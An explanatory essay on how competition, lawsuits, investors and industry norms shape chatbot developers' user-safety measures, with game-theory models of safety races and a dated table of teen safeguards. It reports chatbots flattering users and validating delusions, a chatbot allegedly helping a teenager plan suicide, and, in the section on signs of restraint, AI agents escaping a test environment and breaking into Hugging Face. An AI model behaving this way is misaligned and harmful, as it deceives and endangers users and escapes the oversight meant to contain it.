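# Can industry norms and rival pressure change how chatbot developers protect their users?

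## Chatbot safety behaviour and the forces that might change it

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, made by the US company OpenAI. People use chatbots for schoolwork, office work and search, and some use them for company. A companion chatbot is one designed or used for an ongoing personal, romantic or role-play relationship. A prominent example is Character.AI, where users talk with invented characters. Pew Research Center's *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (2025) reports that 64% of 1,458 US teenagers surveyed said they used chatbots, and about three in ten said they used them daily.

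Safety behaviour is the design, testing, age rules, crisis responses, monitoring and reporting that a developer uses to prevent harm to or by its users. A safeguard is a specific protective measure, such as parental controls or a referral to a crisis line. Developers have largely decided their own safety behaviour since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Competitors, investors, professional opinion, the companies' own promises and the law all influence those decisions, but not all in the same direction.

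### The decisions a developer makes

A developer has to decide who may use the product and how strictly to check. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a separate version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI places users in this version if they state an age in that range or if its age prediction software estimates from their behaviour that they are under 18. The software can wrongly put an adult under a teenager's restrictions or leave a teenager in the adult version, and how to balance those errors is also a safety decision.

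Developers shape crisis responses partly through training. OpenAI writes detailed guides to good and bad replies in sensitive conversations, trains its models on them and has clinicians rate the results. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI reported that the clinicians agreed on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, so a developer cannot simply look up the correct answer. Other measures operate outside the model. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a system that can switch to a different model mid-chat when the subject becomes emotional (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

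Developers need to handle long chats separately because a message that looks harmless alone can mean something else after an hour of despairing messages. OpenAI now uses what *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls safety summaries, which are short notes a model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT can draw on them in a later conversation for a limited time. A simpler measure is a reminder to take a break. For intimate chats, developers must decide how far the chatbot may act as a friend or lover. OpenAI's rules for under-18s forbid ChatGPT from using romantic language, encouraging emotional dependence or implying that it has feelings.

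Tests before release catch only the problems someone thought to look for. The former leader of OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing argued in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* that the company had missed a bout of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong or unwell, because it had not run the right tests. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that it was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Its standard tests already covered suicide and self-harm, and that October it added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies for future models.

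The last decision is how to respond when a conversation looks dangerous. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, and a trained reviewer then reads it in context. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass it on for deeper investigation. If investigators find an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. If a teenager with a linked parent account shows signs of acute distress, the parents may get an alert, but not the conversation itself.

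Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an article on OpenAI's record in 2025, describes an investigations team that searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress. The law required the search for child exploitation material. Staffing matters as much as policy. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

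### Vulnerable users and risky users

A vulnerable user is one at raised risk of harm from a conversation, such as a minor or a person who is suicidal, delusional or emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Adults with no history of mental illness can also fall into this group. Fortune (2025) described one such adult, a man named Brooks, who spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks while talking with ChatGPT and broke free with help from a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini.

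A risky user is one whose conversations suggest that they may harm someone else. The same person can be both vulnerable and risky, but the two dangers call for different responses. A vulnerable user may need a gentler reply, a helpline number or a call to a parent. With a risky user, the developer has to weigh the user's privacy against the safety of a third person who has never used the product, and can report the user to the police as a last resort.

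Progress on one type of risk does not automatically carry over to another. In tests of long single conversations that OpenAI reported in May 2026, a set of updates improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. When the warning signs were spread across separate conversations, the gains were 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others. OpenAI did not report the starting levels, so the results show which problem improved more but not how often the model still fails.

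### How many people

OpenAI gave the fullest public estimate of scale in October 2025. ChatGPT then had 800 million weekly users, according to chief executive Sam Altman, whose figure appears in ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. By early December 2026 the number had passed 1.2 billion, according to a Bloomberg report that the Chinese news site DoNews relayed. The last column below applies the 2025 shares to that larger base only to illustrate size, since the shares may have changed.

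| Sign in a week's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | People, at 1.2 billion users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 840,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.8 million |

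The rows overlap because one user can show several signs, so adding them up would overstate the total. The estimates are also uncertain, a problem OpenAI compared to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has a disease and a test is right 99% of the time, then among a million people the test finds 99 of the 100 who are ill, but also wrongly picks out about 10,000 who are well. A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. The suicide row is also biased towards undercounting, since it includes only users with explicit indicators and leaves out those who hint. The share of users in distress doesn't measure harm done by the chatbot, because some of these people would have been in the same state without it.

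All three categories describe vulnerable users, and OpenAI gave no matching estimate for risky ones. Its later figures, from October 2026, measure how long teenagers use ChatGPT. Teenagers averaged under 15 minutes a day, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch, according to a Reuters report in Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). An average that low is compatible with a small group of very heavy users, and the two best-known lawsuits involve heavy users.

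### The Garcia and Raine lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its two founders and Google, in a Florida federal court on 22 October 2024. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February, aged 14. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, Garcia (2025) told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that she was the first person in the United States to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*, she alleges that her son's mental health declined soon after he began using the product, and that when he expressed suicidal thoughts to one of the characters, its replies kept returning to the subject.

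In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2024), Garcia argues that the chatbot is a defective product. Her complaint says the company designed it to pass for a person, marketed it as suitable for children under 13 and failed to warn parents. It also says a safer design was feasible with "a negligible, if any, increase in production cost". Garcia blames competition, alleging that developers launched their products without adequate safety features to gain a foothold in the market. She asked for filters on harmful content, warnings to minors and their parents, and limits on the use of children's data, according to NewsNation's *Woman says teen son died by suicide amid relationship with AI chatbot*.

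Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their son Adam had died by suicide on 11 April, aged 16. In *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), his parents allege that he began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024 and by March was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day on it. They claim that the chatbot became his closest confidant, drew him away from his family and helped him plan his death. They say OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but the company never stopped a conversation, although it routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model to one week under pressure from Google's competing launch, and they sued unnamed investors for allegedly pressing for speed.

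These are one side's claims, written to win a case. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* quotes a public statement in which OpenAI conceded that there had been moments when its systems "did not behave as intended in sensitive situations". The claim about flagged messages seems to conflict with the report that OpenAI was not searching chats for distress, but both can be true if software scored the messages and nobody looked at the scores. In that case, the missing safeguard was a decision to act on information the company already had.

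### Five forces

Most of the relevant safeguards came after Garcia's suit, but forces besides the courts also contributed to them.

Competition can weaken or strengthen user protection. In a race to the bottom, each firm cuts protection because it expects to lose business to rivals that cut theirs. Both families allege roughly this. But a firm may also copy a competitor's safeguard to avoid looking careless by comparison. An industry norm is a practice that developers follow partly because they expect other developers to follow it and to disapprove of those who do not, so it works more through developers' opinions of each other than through sales.

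Investors provide the money and may want growth, or may want legal trouble resolved before it lowers the value of their shares. A voluntary commitment is a public promise about conduct that no law required the company to make. Its persistent weakness is the free rider, a firm that benefits from the reputation an industry promise creates without doing the work of keeping it. Some older industries have responded to free riders by funding a self-regulatory body to set rules for its members and perhaps inspect or punish them.

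Law includes statutes, lawsuits, official investigations and the expectation of any of these. That expectation predates the cases above. Garcia's complaint opens with a 2023 letter in which 54 attorneys general warned of a "race against time" to protect children from AI.

### Telling the causes apart

These forces tend to act at around the same time. In June 2026, several states subpoenaed OpenAI over user safety while the company was preparing to sell stock to the public (Associated Press, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). In August, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion and limit teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram to settle claims that it had designed the platforms to addict children. OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens that same month. Legal pressure, the planned stock sale and competition could each have contributed to the release. Even if a rival had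 released a similar product in July, that would be little evidence that competition prompted OpenAI's, since both companies might have been responding to the same legal threat.

Four tests help to narrow the possibilities, and none of them settles a case alone.

Timing is the most obvious evidence of what caused a safety change, but it misleads when one looks only at announcements. OpenAI published a post on its safety work the day the Raines sued, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* noted, and improved ChatGPT's handling of distress on 3 October. Although these dates suggest that the suit prompted both, OpenAI had already said at the launch of GPT-5 that it was working on better tests for distress. The Raines' suit may have hastened the October update, but it cannot have started the work. Garcia's suit, by then ten months old, remains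 a possible cause.

The history of OpenAI's break reminder suggests that safeguards can also start with a company's own staff. Safety researchers took the idea from a study of heavy users published in March 2025. Some colleagues thought the study was too small, and the suggestion went no further until reports of severe effects on some users emerged months later, according to an article on OpenAI's record excerpted by the MIT Media Lab. The date of a safeguard may therefore show when outside pressure overcame an objection, long after staff proposed it.

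If two developers face the same statute or similar suits and only one of them acts, the law cannot be the whole explanation. Character Technologies and OpenAI come close to such a pair. Both faced wrongful death claims over teenagers, and Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy group, helped to bring both cases. Character Technologies later barred minors from open-ended chats on Character.AI, whereas OpenAI built a version of its chatbot for them. The comparison is imperfect because a companion service and a general assistant depend on intimate conversation to different degrees, and that alone would probably make the companies respond somewhat differently.

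How much a safety measure costs a firm is some evidence of how strong the pressure behind it was. A helpline number at the foot of a reply costs almost nothing, and a company might add one for publicity. Publicity is a less likely reason to turn away paying users or delay a launch. If Garcia is right that a safer design adds almost nothing to production costs, the expense comes from lost use, since an effective break reminder sends people away. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that in nearly half of the teenage conversations where a reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. There was no comparison group to show how many would have stopped anyway, so the figure gives only an upper limit on the use lost to reminders.

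How long a safeguard lasts is also evidence of why it was adopted. If it disappears once the headlines fade, or is missing from a new model, it probably owed more to publicity than to any settled norm or rule. In October 2025 OpenAI added to its standard tests and promised to use the additions for future releases, so outsiders can look for them when each new model appears. Comparing the scores is harder, because OpenAI warned at the time that its measuring tools would change and that later results might not be comparable with earlier ones. It could therefore keep a test under the same name while changing the standard it applies.

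## The argument that competition lowers safety

The Garcia and Raine complaints both blame competition for missing safeguards. Researchers had worked out a general version of that charge years before either family sued. On this view, competing firms can end up with less safety than any of them wants, even if the people who run them are not careless. The argument has four premises:

1. Safeguards cost a developer time or users.
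2. Users cannot easily see how safe a product is, so they do not reward the safer one.
3. When one developer holds back, its rivals gain.
4. No developer can bind the others to hold back too.

A developer in this position falls behind its rivals if it spends more on safety, and it gets little in return. Asking its rivals to spend more too does not help, because each rival does best by agreeing and then not raising its spending.

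### Two formal versions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Enmity, e, is how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

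If nobody knows how skilled any team is, a team that cuts its safety level s slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by μ. Winning is worth s × e more to the team than letting a rival win, where e is the enmity between teams. The cut also adds a risk of disaster, but the team bears that risk only if it wins, which happens one time in n with n equally matched teams. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at complete safety (s = 1) if μ/(en) is above 1. With two bitter rivals (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team settles on s = 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five such teams, the chance is 80%. With two teams and an enmity of 0.5, it is zero.

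The race becomes more dangerous if the two bitter rivals can see each other's skill. The chance of disaster rises from 50% to about 67%, because a leader whose rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead.

The chatbot market fits this model only loosely. The market has no finish line, and a harmful chatbot mostly hurts its users, whereas a disaster in the model is equally bad for every team. The second difference probably strengthens the argument, because a chatbot developer bears little of the damage unless a court, a regulator or the public holds it responsible.

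In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied the same reasoning to companies that sell AI systems. They argue that safety requires spending on testing and research, can delay a release or weaken performance, and can mean giving up income from products a company decides not to build. Companies normally recover some of that money because buyers avoid products they know to be dangerous. But customers can't inspect a neural network, and some of the people a system harms, such as the victims of a risky user, were never customers and so can't respond by canceling a subscription.

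Askell and colleagues also describe how the argument could fail. Being first may be worth little, since late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. Companies would then have less reason to rush. They also ask why drug companies, which gain a great deal from reaching the market early, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible explanation is that regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers have raised minimum safety standards to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept.

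### A worked example with two firms

Suppose two chatbot developers can each be strict or loose. Being strict means testing for a long time and setting firm limits on what the chatbot will do. The invented numbers below stand for everything each developer cares about, such as income, growth and reputation.

| Firm's choice | Rival's choice | Firm's payoff with no norm or penalty | Firm's payoff under a norm | Firm's payoff with a penalty |
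|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Loose | Strict | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Strict | Loose | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Loose | Loose | 4 | 4 | 1 |

With no norm or penalty, two strict firms get 6 each. If only one is loose, it gets 8 by taking customers from the other, which drops to 3. If both are loose, neither has an edge and they get 4 each. A firm therefore does better by being loose whether its rival is strict (8 rather than 6) or loose (4 rather than 3). Both firms reason this way and end up with 4 each, although they would have got 6 each if both had been strict.

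Adding an industry norm changes one of these payoffs. If a firm is loose while its rival is strict, other developers, job applicants and the press think less of it, which lowers its payoff from 8 to 5. A firm with a strict rival therefore now prefers to be strict. A firm with a loose rival still prefers to be loose, since nobody singles it out for doing what everyone does. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both firms are strict and one where both are loose, because in either case neither firm can gain by switching alone.

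The outcome depends on what each firm expects its rival to do. Askell and colleagues give a formula that weights each payoff by p, the chance that the rival will cooperate. Here being strict has an expected payoff of 6p + 3(1 − p), and being loose has one of 5p + 4(1 − p), so strict is better only if p is above one half. A norm therefore holds only while others keep it, and a firm that merely suspects its rival of loosening its rules has a reason to loosen its own first. Some developers have built this reasoning into their safety policies, with clauses that let them relax a rule if a rival does.

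A penalty works differently because it does not depend on what the rival does. If an expected fine or court award takes 3 from a loose firm's original payoff, the firm gets 5 against a strict rival and 1 against a loose one, while a strict firm gets 6 and 3. Being strict is better in both cases, so the only stable outcome is that both firms are strict. A 10% chance of losing 30 gives this expected loss of 3. If the chance falls to 5%, the expected loss is 1.5, and a firm with a strict rival again does better by being loose, getting 6.5 instead of 6. A severe law that officials rarely enforce could therefore fail.

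Real firms make these choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation more likely. A firm that loosens its protections gains 2 in the first year, but if its rival responds by loosening for good, it loses 2 in every later year. Even without a norm or a law, the firm does better to stay strict if it gives each year more than half the weight of the year before. The threat of retaliation works only if the rival can see what the firm has done. Askell and colleagues concede that it may be unclear whether a company is keeping to an agreement, and that a company may fall short without meaning to.

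The most detailed evidence on whether real developers face payoffs like these is about OpenAI, because so many of its employees have spoken to reporters.

### One week of testing for GPT-4o

A new internal protocol required OpenAI staff to test GPT-4o for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone build a bioweapon, before its launch in May 2024. Three people familiar with the matter told the Washington Post, in a report reprinted in the Sun Journal, that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and the testers compressed the work into one week.

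OpenAI did not dispute the timetable. A member of the testing team acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed" but said a week was enough, and a spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process". The team had run rehearsals and lined up human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with senior managers in April that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The company promised to allow more time in future.

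The episode supports the premise that safety work takes time, and it suggests that a launch date can take priority over it. It is weaker evidence that pressure from rivals was responsible, because the people who spoke to the newspaper blamed a date that OpenAI's own leaders had chosen. The claim that Google's competing launch determined that date comes from the Raines' lawsuit. The hurried tests also dealt with catastrophic risks, not with suicidal or dependent users, so more time for those tests would not necessarily have protected someone like Adam Raine.

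OpenAI has since split up its team for assessing catastrophic risks and moved the work on biology and cybersecurity into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* offers a favourable reading of the change, that a central team's warnings can be filed without anyone acting on them. The change may also mean that testers answer to people who have to ship a product.

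### The update that users preferred

About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT when OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. Users preferred the answers from a candidate known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, four employees told the New York Times, whose investigation Khaleej Times reprinted.

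HH was also sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this probably happened. During training, a model writes replies, reward signals score them, and the training process makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give better ratings to replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

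Before a launch, OpenAI also asks in-house experts to talk to the model, a step it calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought HH seemed off. Three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, but OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and had worried more about tone and style. Both accounts say that OpenAI gave more weight to good results from user tests than to the experts' doubts. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

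OpenAI began releasing HH, a new version of ChatGPT's model, on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained that ChatGPT was praising them too much. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday. On 2 May it said the launch had been "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases that had behaviour problems, even when user tests looked good.

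The case only partly supports the premise that users can't see how safe a product is. Users noticed this fault within hours, once it was extreme enough to mock. Milder flattery was harder to notice, and the people in the A/B tests had liked it. OpenAI restored a version from late March that Altman said was also too sycophantic. That version was better than earlier ones at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI did not want to lose those gains. Public complaints led OpenAI to replace the version people were mocking with a milder one that could still do harm in long private conversations.

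No rival appears in either account of the launch decision. OpenAI had begun tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, over some internal objections, and by April 2025 the rate at which people returned had become an important measure of success. A company with no competitors could have made the same choice because it wanted to grow. Supporting the race argument therefore requires evidence that competition, and not just the wish for more users, led a firm to cut protection.

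### GPT-4o's return and the "Code Orange" memo

GPT-5, which became ChatGPT's default model in August 2025, was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional ideas. That October, Stanford University psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, compared the two models. The director of the Stanford lab said that GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave advice suited to the condition, but missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

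When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users hated the change. They described GPT-5 as cold and felt as if they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and Altman said the company had underestimated how much some people valued its qualities. GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT until February 2026.

In this case the developer lost goodwill by releasing a safer product and responded by bringing back the riskier one. That is good evidence that safeguards can drive users away, but it doesn't show that people objected to the safeguards themselves. A chatbot can be warm without agreeing that the user has discovered a secret of the universe, so some of the complaints may have been only about GPT-5's manner.

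The clearest link to competition is a message that Turley sent to all staff in October 2025. He declared a "Code Orange", the middle level of a yellow, orange and red system, according to PPC Land. He wrote that OpenAI was facing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Four employees with access to the company's internal messages described these documents to the New York Times.

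In the same month, Altman said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could become friendlier again. Customers could now choose its personality, such as "friendly" or "quirky". No published description of the memo includes an order to remove a safeguard. Still, the head of the product had told the whole company that its safer chatbot was struggling while competition was at its fiercest, and had set a target for daily users.

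Competitors were gaining on ChatGPT. Google's Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users in July 2025 to 650 million by Google's third-quarter results, according to Fortune (2025). Visits to ChatGPT's website fell below 6 billion in November, its second monthly decline of the year, while visits to Gemini's rose 14.3% to 1.35 billion. Fortune (2025) reported that on 1 December, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "Code Red" and postponed other projects, including advertising, to improve ChatGPT.

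These figures do not show that Gemini gained because OpenAI had become more careful. PPC Land links Gemini's growth to an image generator called Nano Banana, which Google released in August. Gemini 3 then brought stronger reasoning. People may have switched for better pictures and answers, regardless of how ChatGPT handled delusional users.

The race argument depends more on what managers believe than on why customers leave. Askell and colleagues define the payoffs in their game by what each firm expects to happen. If OpenAI's managers thought the safer model was driving users away, they had a reason to soften it whether or not they were right. Better information about why people switch chatbots could therefore weaken a race based partly on a mistaken belief.

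### Why one firm cannot slow the race alone

OpenAI's leaders now publicly accept the remaining premise, that no developer can bind the others. In September 2026, its chief scientist wrote in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that OpenAI would act alone to hold back the training of more powerful models if necessary, but that "broader interventions are required". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race by themselves.

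The same difficulty exists between countries. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told an interviewer that month that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". Competition law, which exists to stop competitors from colluding against customers, also limits what companies can agree on. Askell and colleagues favour joint work on safety, but only in forms that comply with that law.

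There is reason to be sceptical when a company says it can't act alone, since the claim also excuses it from acting. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, responded to the September statements by pointing out that technology companies have long said one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite.

The statements also concern the race to build more capable models, where a company that pauses could lose its lead. Most safeguards for chatbot users require a company to give up much less. A developer can add a crisis-line referral or test for flattery before a launch without its competitors' agreement. Being unable to bind rivals matters most for measures that noticeably reduce use, such as a less agreeable personality or a limit on romantic conversation.

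### Erotica for verified adults

Sexual content is a more direct test of the argument, because at least one rival already offered what OpenAI refused. OpenAI once supplied the technology behind Replika, an app for creating AI friends. Many users fell in love with their chatbots, and in 2020 some OpenAI staff warned that people were becoming dependent on them. The two companies stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. By 2025, TechSpot noted, the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was known for its "Spicy" mode and for looser limits than OpenAI's.

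In mid-October 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, starting in December. He presented this as part of a "treat adult users like adults" principle. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn't the 'moral police of the world'*). The announcement came in the same month as the Code Orange, so competition is a plausible motive, though Altman did not give it as his reason.

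OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. It then delayed the feature again, saying it had more important upgrades to work on and that "getting the experience right will take more time", according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. It shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026.

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on Financial Times reporting, gives several reasons for the decision. Engineers struggled to make models produce explicit material without also producing illegal scenarios. In internal tests, the age prediction software misjudged the age of about one user in ten. Advisers warned that sexual conversations could create unhealthy attachments, some employees doubted that the feature fitted OpenAI's mission, and some investors thought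 the likely income was too small to justify the risk. OpenAI said it would study the long-term effects of such conversations before deciding. On 6 September 2026 the plan still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI's announcement fits the race argument, but its retreat does not. In the two-firm example, a strict firm with a loose rival can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by loosening, so it should loosen too. OpenAI had a loose rival but stayed strict, so its real payoffs must have been different. The reported reasons suggest that it expected little income from loosening. They also suggest that it expected a large penalty, because it already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, and several US states had passed or proposed laws on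 age checks for adult material.

Disapproval from OpenAI's own staff and advisers also played a part, even though Grok had already gone further. In the example, disapproval no longer hurts a company once its rival has looser protections. Professional opinion inside a company may last longer, because people who think a product is dangerous don't necessarily change their minds when a competitor sells it. Technical problems are a simpler explanation for at least some of the delay, since OpenAI could not yet build the feature it had promised, whatever its incentives.

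### Signs of restraint

OpenAI's record also contains the best reply to the race argument, because the company has taken several steps that a firm in a simple race to the bottom would not have taken. It withdrew the April 2025 update within days, although users had preferred it in tests. It made GPT-5 less flattering than the model before it. In August 2026 it introduced ChatGPT for Teens. That summer it also paused some of its work on advanced models after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026) reported that the company scrapped a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September over safety concerns.

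These decisions are not equally strong evidence, because some required a bigger commercial sacrifice than others. Withdrawing the April update probably hurt OpenAI's business very little. The flattery had become a public embarrassment, vocal users wanted it gone, and the company could return to an earlier version within a day, so the withdrawal served both commercial interest and safety. The decision to launch the update tested the company's priorities because those two aims conflicted, and OpenAI went with the usage figures.

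ChatGPT for Teens applies only to minors, and legal pressure may have prompted it. It shows that a developer can accept tighter limits for one group while competing hard for other users. Pausing the work and scrapping the model were probably bigger sacrifices, since both gave competitors time to catch up. But the pause followed a serious security failure, and neither decision was about how a chatbot treats a person in distress.

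GPT-5 is the strongest evidence both for and against the argument. OpenAI released a model that was measurably better for vulnerable users while Gemini was growing quickly, and kept it as the default despite the complaints. That is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the argument, in which the less strict model always wins. Yet OpenAI also restored GPT-4o within days, and two months later its head of product was treating the safer model's lack of appeal as an emergency. Competition didn't stop OpenAI from introducing the safer model, but it made it harder to keep that model as strict as it was at launch.

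## When one developer adopts another's safeguard

Rivals can also push a developer towards more protection. A developer may copy a safeguard a competitor already offers, or add one because it expects other developers to think badly of it if it doesn't. Between August 2025 and August 2026, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all announced measures for young users, sometimes within days of each other. The close timing could be due to a shared norm, copying, or several companies reacting to the same bad news.

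### What makes a practice a norm

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gives an exact definition of a social norm in *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She wrote it about people, but it fits companies with little change. A rule is a norm among developers if enough of them meet four conditions:

1. The developer knows the rule and the situations it covers.
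2. It believes that enough other developers follow the rule.
3. It believes that enough of them think it ought to follow the rule too.
4. It prefers to follow the rule as long as it believes both of these things, and would not want to otherwise.

Bicchieri's definition of a norm covers both people who comply because they accept that others may expect it of them and people who comply only if they could be punished for not doing so. Punishment for breaking a norm is informal, such as gossip, open criticism or exclusion from the group.

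The last condition separates norms from habits and principles. People brush their teeth whether or not their neighbours do, so brushing is not a norm in this sense, however common it is. When Anthropic began testing its models for sycophancy in 2022, it could not have been following an industry norm, because no general practice existed at the time.

Norms matter most where each party gains by breaking a rule but all do better if everyone keeps it. Bicchieri argues that a norm turns such a situation into one where each party wants to do what the others do. The norm had this effect in the two-firm example.

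A company may instead copy a safeguard to win customers or avoid an unflattering comparison, and would do so even if no other developer cared. Companies can also react separately to the same shock, such as a lawsuit or a news story, in which case each would have acted even if the others had not existed.

A developer's reason for copying a safeguard becomes clearer if a rival later drops it. A company that was following a norm then has less reason to keep the safeguard. One that wanted to attract customers will keep it as long as it attracts them, and one that feared a lawsuit will keep it as long as the threat lasts. But developers rarely drop child-safety measures in public, so outsiders mostly have to infer motives from the timing and design of safeguards and from what companies say.

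### Who introduced what, and when

The dates below come mainly from the companies' own announcements. The date for Character.AI comes from *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The entry for Google comes from Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026), and Gizmodo reported Anthropic's June 2026 change.

| Date | Developer | Measure |
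|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Character.AI | Parental controls |
| 2025 | Google | Age checks on YouTube accounts |
| 4 August 2025 | OpenAI | Break reminders during long sessions |
| Late August 2025 | Meta | Separate chatbot rules for teenagers on self-harm, eating disorders and romance |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI | Promise of parental controls within a month |
| 16 September 2025 | OpenAI | Plan for age prediction |
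| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI | Parental controls, with alerts to parents about self-harm |
| 18 December 2025 | OpenAI | Written principles for users under 18; early rollout of age prediction |
| 18 December 2025 | Anthropic | Software in development to detect underage users |
| 20 January 2026 | OpenAI | Wider rollout of age prediction |
| 26 February 2026 | Meta | Alerts to parents about self-harm searches on Instagram |
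| 8 June 2026 | Anthropic | Updated privacy policy, with age verification planned |
| 13 July 2026 | OpenAI | Alerts to parents when a linked teenager is banned for violent activity |
| 16 July 2026 | Meta | Alerts to parents about self-harm in chats with Meta AI |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI | ChatGPT for Teens |

The table may not show every safeguard a company has. Meta offered parental controls on teenagers' accounts by September 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Meta pledge fixes, parental control after teen suicide* (2025). Google's only entry is for YouTube, which is not a chatbot, and xAI has no entries.

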